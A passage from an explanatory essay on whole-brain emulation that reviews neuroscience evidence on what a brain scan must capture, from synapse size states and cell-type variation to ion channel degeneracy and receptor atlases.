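The team looked at 160 pairs of cells joined by exactly two synapses. Both synapses were small in 49 per cent of the pairs and both were large in 33 per cent. The other 18 per cent had one of each, whereas chance would produce about 49 per cent. After the team accounted for this shared state, small or large, the remaining variation in the two synapses' sizes was uncorrelated. Synapses far apart on the two cells shared their state at least as often as close ones, so the cause is probably something that reaches the entire neuron, such as its spikes.

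Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that learning switches synapses between the two states, while much of the graded part is spontaneous fluctuation. If so, an emulation could use the state read from the person and fill in the rest with a random draw. They also suggest that the graded part may instead come from learning signals confined to one stretch of dendrite, in which case it could contain memories too. This second explanation fits better with Bartol's pairs, which lay on the same dendrite and matched closely in size. Comparing many pairs of synapses on the same branch with pairs on different branches of the same two cells would help to distinguish the two explanations.

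The evidence for two states is modest. The test for two peaks only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04), and the peaks disappeared when the team included synapses from axons whose cell bodies lay outside the block. Mixing several cell types may have blurred the peaks, as the team believes, or the two-state pattern may occur only in this one kind of connection.

### The precision a scan needs

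The table estimates the effects of various measurement errors. It combines figures from both experiments, although they come from different species and brain regions, and assumes that errors are random and proportional to size.

| Typical error in measured spine volume | Distinguishable sizes | Bits per synapse | Synapses assigned to the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 4.7 | 6% |
| 10% | 17 | 4.1 | 7% |
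| 25% | 8 | 3.0 | 8% |
| 50% | 4 | 2.1 | 12% |

Even a perfect measurement assigns some synapses to the wrong state, because the two groups overlap. Calling every synapse small would be wrong 23 per cent of the time. A measurement error of 25 per cent does little harm if only the state matters, but loses more than a third of the capacity if the full range of sizes matters.

Memories can survive a loss of capacity because each one is spread over many synapses. In the example of the brother's name, where the learned changes add up to 1,000 units, a random error of 25 per cent in each synapse's strength would add only about 36 units of noise. The name would survive, even though the error in each synapse is several times larger than the learned change.

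Rounding each measurement to "small" or "large" would be riskier. Most of those learned changes are too small to move a synapse from one group to the other, so rounding would discard much of the memory. A scan should therefore keep the measured size of every synapse, even if it is rough. Theorists have started to study how well memories can be recovered from such data. *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* includes a noise term partly because spine volume is an imperfect guide to synaptic strength. Its model network is far simpler than a brain.

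### Classes of synapse by protein

Synapses of the same size can contain different proteins. To map this variety across the entire mouse brain, Seth Grant's group at the University of Edinburgh engineered mice in which two proteins that hold receptors in place, PSD95 and SAP102, glow in different colours. Some excitatory synapses contain one of these proteins and some contain both. The group sorted about a billion synapses into 37 subtypes by colour, size, shape and brightness. Each brain region had its own mixture of subtypes, and the mixtures were most varied in the regions responsible for higher mental functions.

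A planner could fill in a region's mixture of synapse subtypes from other brains, or measure it from a small sample, but the mixture doesn't specify the subtype of any given synapse. Standard electron microscopy doesn't identify the proteins that define them, so reading the subtypes would require extra labels.

Grant's group also found that individual synapses keep their PSD95 for anywhere from hours to several months. Long-lived PSD95 was most common in the cortex and in part of the hippocampus, and became more common with age. A synapse can outlast its proteins, but the proteins' lifetime could still affect how easily the synapse changes. An emulation with the wrong lifetimes might start with the right memories but forget them too fast, and a test in the first week would not detect the error.

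Little is known about how synapses differ from person to person. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues reconstructed 12,974 synapses in post-mortem tissue from three people's entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus. Average synapse density varied between the three people by 1 to 12 per cent, depending on the layer, and the average area of an excitatory synapse varied by 3 to 20 per cent. Average area also varied by 10 to 19 per cent between samples from different spots, so much of the apparent difference between people could come from where the samples were taken.

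Three people are too few to show what is normal, but the results suggest that population averages are a reasonable starting point for estimating the overall distribution of a person's synapse sizes. Sampling that person's synapses would reveal a 20 per cent shift in their average size, but not which ones are large.

A memory may also leave lasting changes in a synapse's proteins. *The Scaffolds of Memory*, a conference poster from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, compares mouse synapses four weeks after fear learning. Synapses from neurons that had been active during the learning differed from those of other neurons in several proteins, including the SHANK family, which helps to organize excitatory synapses. A scan would need to read these differences separately only if some of them change a synapse's strength or durability without changing its size.

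### Evidence that synapses store memories

Much of the case for reading every synapse depends on the belief, shared by most of the neuroscientists in the earlier survey, that memories are stored in synapses. The best-known experiments identify the cells involved in a memory. Researchers engineer mice so that neurons active during a frightening event, such as a mild shock, make a light-sensitive protein. Later, in a harmless cage, they shine light on those neurons and the mouse freezes as if it remembered the shock. Murthy, Somatakis and colleagues (2023), in *Arc-driven mGRASP highlights CA1 to CA3 synaptic engrams*, note that manipulating these neurons, called engram cells, can create or erase memories. But activating a whole cell doesn't show whether the memory is in its synapses or somewhere else in the cell.

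Experiments that change particular synapses are more informative. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reviews several. In one, experimenters taught animals to fear artificial stimulation of a nerve pathway that carries sound signals to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Stimulating the pathway in a pattern that weakens synapses then removed the fear, and a pattern that strengthens them brought it back. In another, experimenters used light to shrink only the spines that had grown while a mouse learned a movement, and the mouse lost the skill.

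Perhaps the most telling case involved two fear memories that shared many cells. Weakening the synapses that belonged to one memory impaired that memory and left the other intact. This would be hard to explain if the memories were stored only in properties of whole cells, such as excitability.

Abraham and colleagues still find no conclusive proof, because weakening a synapse might block access to a memory stored elsewhere. A stronger test would be to copy a set of synaptic changes into an animal that had never had the experience and see whether it acquired the memory. They found very little evidence that anyone can do this. An emulation would attempt something similar, copying the synaptic changes into a computer instead of an animal.

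Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues trained mice to fear a cage by shocking them there, then immediately gave them a drug that blocks protein production. The mice later showed no fear in the cage, and their engram cells lacked the usual strengthened synapses. Yet when the team activated those cells with light, the mice froze. The memory may have survived in the pattern of connections, with strong synapses needed mainly for normal recall. Reading both the wiring and the strengths would capture the memory in either case, but reading only the strengths and filling in the wiring by rule could miss it.

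Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, labelled the cells that were active while mice learned an association, known as engram cells, then used an electron microscope to reconstruct the connections between two hippocampal areas. They found no strong preference for engram cells to connect to one another, contrary to the popular theory that cells that fire together become wired together. The engram cells had instead expanded their connections through multisynaptic boutons, swellings on the axon that each contact several partners, whether or not those partners had been active during the learning.

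This finding suggests that looking for tightly linked groups of cells in a scan won't be enough to find a memory. It doesn't show that memories are stored outside synapses, because a memory could still depend on the strength of particular contacts. Copying a brain doesn't require finding individual memories, but the scan must identify every partner of a multisynaptic bouton.

Other results on these structures are mixed. Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1* that the most complex of them became less common after fear learning. The change may depend on which cells researchers examine, since engram cells are a minority. Age could matter too. Aziz, Kraev and colleagues (2019) found in *Multi-input Synapses, but Not LTP-Strengthened Synapses, Correlate with Hippocampal Memory Storage* that memory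 in old mice correlated with spines that receive more than one input, and not with strengthened synapses. Many people who want a back-up copy of themselves will be old when they are scanned. If human brains change in the same way, a scan that measured synapse size well but often missed a spine's second input would lose more of an old person's memories than a young person's.

### Synapses that change or disappear

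Many synapses disappear within days or weeks, while some memories last for decades. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* cites turnover in rodents of up to 15 per cent of spines a day in sensory cortex and 5 per cent in motor cortex. Small new spines appear and disappear, but many large ones last for months. If all spines were equally likely to vanish, a daily loss of 15 per cent would leave fewer than one in a hundred after a month. The large spines could hold the lasting memories. The brain might also spread each memory over so many synapses that it survives the loss of some, or restore it by replaying it during sleep. Part of the memory may even be stored inside the neurons.

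Spines that persist still change size. Dorkenwald and colleagues cite experiments in which large fluctuations continued after drugs had blocked neural activity, so learning can't have caused them. If a synapse's exact size drifts within weeks while the person's memories stay the same, the scan doesn't need to capture that exact size. The scan's error in measuring a synapse could be allowed to be as large as the synapse's drift in a month, much as the finished emulation's traits may differ from the person's by a month's change. This limit would be safe only if the errors are random rather than in the same direction across synapses.

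Hibernation is a more extreme case. When a ground squirrel hibernates and its brain cools to near freezing, many of its spines shrink or disappear, then grow back within hours of warming. Experiments on whether hibernating animals keep what they learned beforehand have given mixed results. Where memories do survive, either the remaining synapses are sufficient or something other than the lost spines preserves enough information to rebuild them. A brain could also lose spines while it cools before preservation, and the scan would then record a brain with missing synapses. The chemicals that fix the tissue should therefore reach it before it has cooled very far.

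### Which properties to read

The table applies the four questions for sorting quantities to the properties of a synapse.

| Property | Where its value should come from |
|---|---|
| Position on the dendrite and number of synapses in each connection | The wiring scan |
| Size | Read for every synapse, even if imprecisely |
| Conversion from size to strength | Human recordings for each cell type, adjusted to a sample of this person's tissue |
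| Release probability | Estimated from size, docked vesicles and the types of both cells |
| Short-term dynamics | Filled in by cell type; sample inhibitory synapses more heavily |
| Protein subtype | Sampled in each region; read for every synapse if it alters strength or durability independently of size |
| Vesicles used up just before preservation | Ignored |

The entry for release probability is the least certain. If size and cell type predict it poorly, an emulation could have the right average strength at every synapse and still respond wrongly to bursts of spikes. Researchers could check this by repeating Holler's experiment in human tissue, using trains of spikes instead of single ones, and testing whether the images predict how each connection facilitates or depresses.

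## Cell types and the state of individual neurons

A neuron's response to its input depends partly on its ion channels, which cannot be read from the wiring diagram or the size of its synapses. Experiments on single cells show that a neuron's type only partly determines which channels it has and in what amounts, so a planner could not look them up by type alone.

### How biologists define a type

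The oldest way to classify neurons is by shape, meaning where the dendrites spread and where the axon goes. Neurons can also be classified by electrical behaviour, which an experimenter measures by sealing a fine glass pipette onto a living cell, injecting current and recording the voltage. Useful features include the width of each spike and how much the cell's firing slows (adaptation) during a long input.

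The newest criterion is gene expression. A cell copies the genes it is using into RNA, and a sequencing machine can count the copies from thousands of genes in one cell. Software then groups cells with similar counts. In the cortex these groups form a hierarchy, in which excitatory and inhibitory neurons each divide into families, such as the inhibitory Pvalb, Sst and Vip cells, and the families divide into dozens of fine types.

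Classifying neurons by shape, firing or gene expression could give different results. To check whether they do, experimenters use Patch-seq. They record from a neuron, fill it with dye to reveal its shape, and then suck out some of its contents through the same pipette to sequence the RNA.

### Genes, shape and firing in the same cell

In a 2020 study, Nathan Gouwens and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Brain Science used Patch-seq on more than 4,200 inhibitory neurons from mouse visual cortex and reconstructed the shapes of 517 of them. They defined 28 types in which gene expression, shape and firing agreed, fewer than gene expression alone would give.

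Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, studied 1,329 excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Most families had distinct shapes and firing patterns, but the fine types within a family merged into one another. The more two types differed in gene expression, the more they tended to differ electrically (*r* = 0.60). The team compared the family tree of cortical cells to a banana plant, with a few broad leaves, rather than an olive tree, with many small ones.

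A model that used the expression of 25 genes predicted 38 per cent of the variance in 17 electrical features. When limited to ion channel genes, it predicted 33 per cent. These figures are lower than the share of lasting variation that genes could explain, because noise in the recordings and the RNA counts adds variance that no model can predict. But they also include the large differences between families, so they are weak evidence of how well genes distinguish two cells of the same family.

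*Combined statistical-biophysical modeling links ion channel genes to physiology* describes 955 of the same cells by 13 settings each, such as the density of each kind of channel, chosen so that a model neuron fires like the real one. These settings identified a cell's family 75.4 per cent of the time, but its fine type only 24.6 per cent. Gene expression predicted 17 per cent of the variance in the settings. Repeating the analysis on a larger dataset from visual cortex did not make fine types much easier to tell apart.

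*The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass* (Werner, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the Gouwens data and shows the same pattern. Expression of 25 genes separated five families of inhibitory neurons, while the electrical measurements mostly placed the cells along a single scale, from Vip-like to Lamp5-like. The comparison is biased towards genes, because biologists used gene expression to define the families. The overlap in electrical behaviour is partly convenient for an emulation, since confusing two fine types that fire alike may do little harm.

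### Variation within a type

Some of the variation within a type is related to gene expression. In one Vip type, Scala and colleagues found large differences in how far a cell's voltage rebounded after a negative current. The cells with the weakest rebound had gene expression most like that of a neighbouring type, which also had a weak rebound.

In *Human neocortical expansion involves glutamatergic neuron diversification*, Berg, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) recorded from human cortex that surgeons had removed in 90 operations. They matched 385 neurons to five excitatory types in layers 2 and 3. The most common type, FREM3, spans both layers and changes gradually with depth. Half of the 18 electrical features measured, 37 of 58 measures of shape and the expression of 790 genes varied with the cell's distance from the brain's surface.

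A wiring scan already records every cell's depth and shape, so a planner could replace the average for FREM3 with a curve that gives the expected settings at each depth. Only the variation around that curve would then need to be read from the person or drawn from other cells. Depth won't help everywhere, though. In the mouse stellate cells described earlier, position explained none of the variance in spike threshold.

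Reading each cell's RNA is an alternative, but the link between RNA and firing is complicated. *Patch-seq analysis reveals transcriptomic correlates of neuronal firing rate adaptation* (Meng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the genes behind adaptation in Pvalb and Sst cells. Textbook accounts attribute adaptation largely to SK channels, which let potassium out of the cell when calcium builds up inside. The team expected cells with more RNA for SK channels to adapt more, but found no such relationship. Adaptation instead correlated with the expression of genes that affect how much calcium enters during each spike, though this pattern did not hold in Lamp5 cells.

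Meng and colleagues also had to average the cells within each type, because RNA counts from single cells are so noisy that an active gene can register as zero. Only about 35 per cent of the cells passed their quality checks. RNA is also an indirect measure of channel density, because the cell must still make the protein and move it to the right part of the membrane. To find a cell's channel densities, a scan should therefore measure the channel proteins in place.

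### Recognizing a type from an image

An electron microscope can't show RNA or voltage, so anyone with only a wiring scan must infer a cell's type from its anatomy. Clues include the size of the cell body, the folds in its nucleus, the number of spines on its dendrites and the kinds of cell its axon contacts. Large excitatory neurons are easy to spot because their dendrites are spiny and one thick dendrite rises towards the brain's surface.

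Fine types are harder to identify. Clare Gamlin and colleagues (2025) compared the shapes of neurons in the MICrONS block of mouse cortex with a reference set of Patch-seq neurons. They could assign Martinotti cells, a kind of Sst cell whose axon extends to the cortical surface, to several of the 28 types. These types differed in the myelin on their axons and in the cells they contacted, which suggests that the labels reflect real differences between cells.

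Images also contain hints about chemistry. Nils Eckstein and colleagues (2024) trained software to identify which of six transmitters a fly synapse releases, based on how the synapse looks under the microscope. It was right for 87 per cent of synapses, and for 94 per cent of neurons when it combined the results from all of a cell's synapses. A similar method could supply much of the information about excitation and inhibition that the first roundworm connectome lacked.

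A neuron's shape is a limited guide to its type. In the motor cortex data, families of inhibitory neurons overlapped more in shape than in firing. *CAJAL enables analysis and integration of single-cell morphological data using metric geometry* reports that the dendrites of Lamp5 and Vip cells vary little compared with their gene expression, so cells that express different genes can look alike. In one class of excitatory neurons that send axons out of the cortex, dendrites varied in ways that were not matched by differences in gene expression.

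The reference collection would also have to come from humans. Werner and colleagues found that one primate family of inhibitory neurons, Sncg, has no close counterpart in mice, even though mouse atlases use the same name for a different group. Nearly all recordings from living human neurons come from cortex that surgeons removed to reach something deeper. Surgeons almost never remove healthy tissue from the hypothalamus or brainstem, where errors in an emulation could alter temperament. In those regions, a planner may know a cell's type but have no human recording to copy.

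### Different settings with the same output

Different combinations of channel densities and synapse strengths can produce the same behaviour, which is another example of the degeneracy already mentioned for the fly's visual wiring. The standard example comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces a rhythm in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order.

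Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) tested how precisely the parameters of this circuit have to be set. They built a model with one cell for each group, chose each cell from a handful of versions with different channel densities, and varied the strengths of the synapses between the cells. They ran every combination, more than 20 million circuits in all, and compared the rhythms with recordings from real lobsters. About 450,000 circuits, or 2 per cent, matched on all 15 features they checked, including the timing and length of each burst. Among these circuits, the strength of a given synapse could be almost zero in one and large in another.

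Marder's laboratory later found that real animals vary too. In the same identifiable neuron, the density of some channels differed two- to fourfold between crabs. Mammalian neurons can probably vary in the same way. In *Disparate forms of heterogeneities and interactions among them drive channel decorrelation*, Mishra and Narayanan (2018) generated 20,000 models of one type of hippocampal neuron by choosing values for 40 parameters at random. Only 126 matched real cells on nine electrical measurements, and their parameters differed widely. Pairs of parameters were only weakly correlated, so in this model measuring one channel would reveal little about the others.

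Any working set of parameters might be enough for a neuron on its own under normal conditions. But the Prinz circuits worked because their cells and synapses suited each other. An emulation that combined one person's synapses with another person's channel densities could disturb that match, even if every cell fired normally when tested alone. Living neurons adjust their channels and synapses to hold their activity near a set point, and including this process in the emulation might correct some of the mismatch.

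### Why an average can fail

The model neurons in the earlier example fired one spike per burst, but their average fired three, because the channel densities that produce the right firing lie along a curve and their average lies off it. Suppose a cell fires correctly only when the densities of two channels multiply to 4. Cells with densities of 1 and 4, 2 and 2, or 4 and 1 all work. The average cell has 2.33 of each, which multiply to about 5.4, or 36 per cent too high.

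If only the *sum* of the two densities mattered, the working cells would lie on a straight line and their average would work as well. Real neurons are often more like the first case. Brandoit, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times*, describe a neuron's firing with the equation

*d = S(g) × g*

Here *g* is the list of channel densities, and *d* contains three numbers that summarize the channels' combined fast, slow and very slow responses to a voltage change. *S* is a table of weights for each channel's influence at each speed. If *S* were fixed, averaging the channel densities of two cells with the same *d* would always give a cell with that *d*. In the stomatogastric model, the channels alter the calcium inside the cell, and calcium alters other channels. *S* therefore depends on *g*, so the set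 of channel densities that work is curved, and the average of two working cells can fail.

### Drugs and fever

An emulated neuron that fires normally under ordinary conditions may still have settings that make it respond wrongly under unusual ones. For example, if two potassium channels do the same job, only their total density affects firing. A cell with 1 unit of channel A and 4 of channel B then fires identically to a cell with 4 of A and 1 of B. If a drug blocks channel A, the first cell keeps 4 of its 5 units and barely changes, while the second keeps only 1 and may fire wildly.

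If cells of each kind were scattered at random through everyone's brain, an emulation with the right mixture might still predict the person's overall response to the drug. But if most of her cells relied on channel A, an emulation built from other people's cells would underestimate the drug's effect, which could be a serious fault if the emulation were meant for testing psychiatric treatments. Neuromodulators such as dopamine also act on ion channels, so the error could appear even without a drug.

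Heat poses a similar problem because it speeds up some channels more than others. Suppose one channel works 2.3 times as fast for each 10 °C of warming and another 1.5 times as fast. In a fever of 40 °C, the first would be 28 per cent faster than at 37 °C and the second 13 per cent faster. The behaviour of cells that depend on them in different proportions would therefore diverge.

Marder's laboratory has seen this in crabs. When the experimenters warmed isolated ganglia from 7 to 23 °C, the rhythm became about four times as fast, but the neurons kept firing in the right order. At higher temperatures the rhythm broke down in different ways in different animals, although their rhythms had looked much alike in the cold. Testing an emulation at only one temperature and without drugs would miss such differences.

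### Working back from spike times

Brandoit and colleagues used their equation to find sets of channel densities that could explain a recording. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million simulated neurons to estimate the slow and very slow parts of *d* from a list of spike times. Another program then chose some of the densities at random and solved the equation for the rest. Because *S* changes with *g*, the program repeated the calculation, and five rounds reduced the remaining error about 15-fold. Each new random choice gave another neuron that should fire the same way.

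The team tested the method on spike times from simulated stomatogastric neurons, 256 for each of four firing patterns. The reconstructed neurons closely matched the originals in firing rate and, where they fired in bursts, in the length and spacing of the bursts. Their channel densities still varied widely. With some retraining, the method also worked for a model of a dopamine neuron, which has different channels.

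So far Brandoit and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated cells whose equations they already knew. It finds channel densities but relies on assumed values for how fast each channel opens, and it can't use the voltage between spikes. It also can't characterize neurons that are silent without input, as many cortical cells are.

The more basic difficulty in copying a particular person's brain is that the method returns many candidates. The stomatogastric model has eight unknown densities, and the spike times constrain only two numbers. Steady firing narrows the options even less than bursting does, because several values of *d* can produce the same steady rate. Spike times alone can therefore show that a filled-in cell is plausible, but not that it has that person's settings. Recording the cell's response to controlled currents would help, and so would measuring one or two of its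 channels directly.

### Differences between people

The broad mix of cell types is similar from person to person. *Spatial cell type composition in normal and Alzheimers human brains* estimates the proportions of cell types across the brains of six donors and reports an average correlation of 0.87 between donors. Researchers at the Allen Institute examined cortex that surgeons had removed from 75 adults with epilepsy or tumours. Nearly every cell nucleus matched one of 125 known cell types, so people seem to share the same set.

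The 75 people did differ in how common each type was and in which genes it expressed, especially among microglia and deep-layer excitatory neurons. Age, sex, ancestry, disease and the cells' momentary state explained only a minority of these differences. Trygve Bakken, who worked on the study, suggests in The Transmitter's *Vast diversity of human brain cell types revealed* that much of the rest may come from things like life experience. Some could also come from how each sample was cut and handled.

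Burger, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-individual variation of cellular and gene-expression properties of the human striatum*, designed their study to distinguish differences between people from handling errors. They processed tissue from about 20 donors at a time as a single sample, then used genetic differences to assign each cell to its donor. They also took several regions from each of 178 donors. If a feature recurs in every region sampled from one person's brain, a dissection error is unlikely to have caused it.

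People with many astrocytes or microglia in one region did tend to have many in others. Across the striatum, the same was true of interneurons, the minority of its neurons that signal only within it. The balance between the striatum's two main kinds of output neuron was not consistent in this way. By the team's conservative estimate, at least half of all pairs of people differ by 1.4-fold or more in their share of microglia in the caudate, a part of the striatum. None of these proportions needs a separate measurement, because they can be calculated from a scan that shows every cell.

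Age did affect the expression of thousands of genes, mostly in ways specific to one cell type, and it changed the striatum's output neurons most. The RNA of a single cell type was typically enough to estimate a donor's age to within about seven years. Sex had little effect on the expression of genes outside the sex chromosomes. When an old person's neurons are filled in from general biology, the data should come from old donors, since data from young donors may make the emulated cells decades too young.

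### What the genome could predict

Reading a person's genome costs a few hundred dollars, and the result applies to nearly every cell in the body. It shows which version of each ion channel and receptor protein the person makes. Some rare variants change how a channel opens, and a few cause epilepsy. If the person has such a variant, an emulation that used the usual version would get every cell with that channel slightly wrong.

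The genome also affects how much of each protein cells make. Burger and colleagues found 9,899 genes whose expression depended on common variants near the gene. About two-thirds of these effects appeared only in certain cell types. The Allen Institute study found effects on 150 to 250 genes in most cell types, but it had fewer donors, and the number detected depends heavily on how many people and cells researchers sample.

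Errors shared by many cells do the most damage to a trait such as temperament, and ignoring an inherited difference in a channel gene would produce such an error. Sequencing the person's genome could therefore improve the type average at almost no cost. However, Burger and colleagues found smaller effects in genes that people can't easily do without, including many ion channel genes. RNA is also an unreliable guide to channel density, as the work on adaptation showed.

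DNA is still a poor predictor of whole traits such as personality. Twin studies attribute around 40 per cent of the variation in personality to genes, but scores calculated from people's DNA explain only a few per cent. The genome can give a starting estimate for each cell type, which should then be corrected using a sample of the person's own cells.

### Memories inside neurons

Type, depth, age and genome don't determine what a cell has learned. Most neuroscientists in the survey described earlier thought that long-term memory consists mainly of changes in synapses, but a minority of researchers think neurons also store some of it internally. If they do, filling in cells from a library would leave out that part of the person's memory.

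The most common internal change after learning is in excitability, or how readily a neuron fires. John Disterhoft's laboratory taught rabbits to blink at a tone that predicted a puff of air to the eye. Afterwards, neurons in the hippocampus fired more easily. The effect was strongest after about a day and was gone within a week, though the rabbits remembered the task for months. Other experiments show that more excitable neurons are more likely to become part of a new memory. Excitability may therefore help determine which cells store a memory without itself storing the memory for long. If so, a scan would not need to record recent changes in excitability.

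A lasting change in excitability would still be poorly suited to storing detailed memories. It affects a neuron's response to all of its thousands of inputs, so it can't easily explain the earlier experiment that impaired only one of two fear memories that shared many cells.

Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, provide better evidence for an internal memory. Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues (2014) worked with ferrets whose higher brain regions they had disconnected. They stimulated the fibres that bring input to a Purkinje cell and, after a fixed delay, a second fibre that acts as a teaching signal. The cell learned to pause its firing at about the right moment, for delays of 150 to 300 milliseconds. Because the team had stimulated the input fibres directly, the input had no obvious pattern that could have indicated the elapsed time. The pause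 also survived a drug that blocks inhibition from neighbouring cells. The team concluded that the cell itself had stored the interval.

Artificial stimulation shows what a Purkinje cell can do, but it may not show how the cell normally keeps time. In an intact brain, different input fibres may be active at different moments, and ordinary synaptic changes could select the fibres active at the right time. Later work by the same group pointed to a receptor at the incoming synapses, so the interval may be stored there rather than deep inside the cell. Nobody has identified a molecule that could be measured to determine the interval.

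If Johansson's team is right, an emulation with perfect wiring and synapse sizes could make the right movements at the wrong times, which would affect speech and piano playing. A human brain has only about 15 million Purkinje cells, so measuring one more kind of molecule in each would add little to the data. Until someone identifies that molecule, the scan should use a preparation that keeps as many kinds of protein as possible intact in these cells.

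Alexis Bédécarrats, David Glanzman and colleagues (2018) reported that RNA can transfer an effect of training from one sea slug to another. They gave slugs electric shocks to the tail, which made them withdraw for longer when touched, then injected RNA from their nervous systems into seven unshocked slugs. These recipients withdrew for about 40 seconds, while slugs that received RNA from unshocked donors withdrew for only a few seconds. Blocking DNA methylation, a chemical change that can silence genes, prevented the effect.

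This was a small experiment on a very simple kind of learning. A sensitized slug reacts more strongly to touch in general, so the RNA may have made the recipients' sensory neurons more excitable, as it did in a dish, without carrying information about an event. To show that RNA can carry a specific memory, researchers would have to train donors to respond to one signal and not another, then find the same preference in the recipients. It is also hard to see how RNA that spread through the whole animal could specify changes at particular synapses.

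Methylation and other epigenetic marks, which alter gene activity without changing the DNA sequence, can last long enough to store a memory. In 2010, Courtney Miller and colleagues reported that fear learning in rats changed the methylation of a gene in the frontal cortex for at least 30 days. Drugs that block methylation impaired the old memory. But such drugs affect many genes in every cell they reach, and a mark in the nucleus, like a change in excitability, acts on the cell as a whole. The marks may be necessary for maintaining strong synapses without recording which synapses are strong. If so, a scan of the synapses would capture the memory, though the emulation would still need rules for maintaining it.

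This evidence suggests that a library of average cells is too simple, but it does not justify reading the full molecular contents of every neuron. The table gives a provisional source for each part of a neuron's state.

| Property | Where its value should come from | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells of each type | The wiring scan | Types that fire differently but look alike |
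| Fine type | Shape, position and connections, checked against RNA from a sample | A marker that a scan can read in every cell |
| Channel densities | A complete set copied from a recorded human cell of similar type, depth, shape and age | Emulated circuits that fail because their cells and synapses don't match |
| Shifts that a person's cells share | Channel proteins in a sample of each type, with the genome as a first estimate | Better prediction of channel densities from DNA |
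| Versions of channel and receptor proteins | The genome | Little is likely to |
| Excitability changes from the past few days | Ignored | Changes that last as long as the memory |
| Learned timing in Purkinje cells | Unknown; preserve the proteins and read them once someone identifies the right one | Proof that the timing comes from the cell's inputs |

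## Receptor maps, neuromodulators and peptides

Dopamine makes some neurons in the striatum fire more readily and others less readily. The first kind mostly carries a receptor called D1, and the second mostly carries one called D2. An emulation that gave a cell the wrong receptor would reverse dopamine's effect on it, even if the cell's wiring, synapses and ion channels were all correct.

### Fast and slow receptors

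Fast (ionotropic) receptors are ion channels, and slow (metabotropic) receptors act through chemical reactions. A slow receptor's effects can last for seconds or minutes and change how the cell responds to many of its inputs. Glutamate and GABA act on both kinds, while dopamine acts only on slow ones.

Many slow receptors lie outside synapses. Dopamine and serotonin can drift to any nearby cell that has the right receptor, even if no synapse connects it to the neuron that released them. Neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids, spread the same way. Neurons release them from dense-core vesicles, which are larger than the vesicles that hold glutamate or GABA. According to *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023), most if not all neurons in the mouse cortex make several peptides and several peptide receptors.

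Neuromodulators and peptides can change what an entire circuit does without altering its wiring. In the crab's stomach circuit, they can speed up or slow down the rhythm and change which neurons take part in it. In people, drugs that block the receptors for a single peptide, orexin, can treat insomnia.

### The human atlases

The most detailed human atlas comes from three people who died aged 72 to 77. Zilles and Palomero-Gallagher (2017), in *Multiple Transmitter Receptors in Regions and Layers of the Human Cerebral Cortex*, mapped 15 receptors in 44 areas of cortex by autoradiography. They froze each brain, cut it into sections 20 micrometres thick, and soaked the sections in radioactive molecules that bind to one kind of receptor. The sections darkened a film wherever those molecules had stuck. The published densities are averages for three groups of layers in each area: those above layer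 4, layer 4 and those below it.

Cortical areas differed in their mix of receptors. The primary sensory areas, where signals from the senses first reach the cortex, had especially high densities of two types of acetylcholine receptor. Layers differed too, but a receptor that was common in one layer group of an area tended to be common in the others, with an average correlation of 0.83 according to *Topographic Variation in Human Neurotransmitter Receptor Densities*.

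Positron emission tomography (PET) can map receptors in living people. A technician injects a radioactive tracer that binds to one receptor, and the scanner detects where it collects. *Mapping neurotransmitter systems to the structural and functional organization* (Hansen, Shafiei and colleagues, 2022) combines scans of 1,238 healthy people from many laboratories into an atlas of 19 receptors, binding sites and transporters in 100 regions of cortex. Transporters are proteins that pump a transmitter back into cells or load it into vesicles. Many antidepressants work by blocking the one that takes up serotonin.

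No one in the PET atlas had all 19 receptors and transporters measured. Each scan is expensive and exposes the volunteer to radiation, so most studies use only one or two tracers. The atlas therefore describes a composite brain and can't show whether people with many D2 receptors also tend to have many serotonin receptors.

PET also blurs details smaller than a few millimetres. A cube of tissue 4 millimetres across would hold more than three million cells at the density of the Harvard and Google sample of human cortex. Hansen and colleagues calculated how similar each pair of regions was in the PET atlas and in the autoradiography atlas, and the correlation between the two sets of similarities was only 0.38. This is partly because the PET atlas lacks eight of the 15 receptors in the autoradiography atlas.

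### Predicting receptors from RNA

A planner could avoid much of this measurement if gene expression predicted receptor density. The Allen Human Brain Atlas already gives the RNA levels of thousands of genes across the brains of six donors. In *Correspondence between gene expression and neurotransmitter receptor and transporter density*, Hansen, Markello and colleagues (2022) tested whether regions with more RNA for a receptor also had more of the receptor. They covered 27 receptors, binding sites and transporters. The table gives some of their results for PET scans of the cortex.

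| Protein | Kind | Correlation between RNA and density across regions |
|---|---|---|
| 5-HT1A | Slow serotonin receptor | 0.88 |
| MOR | Slow opioid receptor | 0.85 |
| CB1 | Slow cannabinoid receptor | 0.74 |
| D2 | Slow dopamine receptor | 0.71 |
| mGluR5 | Slow glutamate receptor | 0.33 |
| GABA-A | Fast GABA receptor | 0.18 to 0.41, depending on the gene |
| D1 | Slow dopamine receptor | 0.16 |
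| 5-HT1B | Slow serotonin receptor | 0.12 |
| 5-HTT | Serotonin transporter | 0.07 |
| 5-HT6 | Slow serotonin receptor | −0.18 |

Only the first four proteins in the table had consistently high correlations when the team repeated the analysis with smaller regions. Outside the cortex, the correlation for MOR fell to 0.53 and the correlation for D1 rose to 0.87, perhaps because the D1 tracer also binds to other targets in the cortex.

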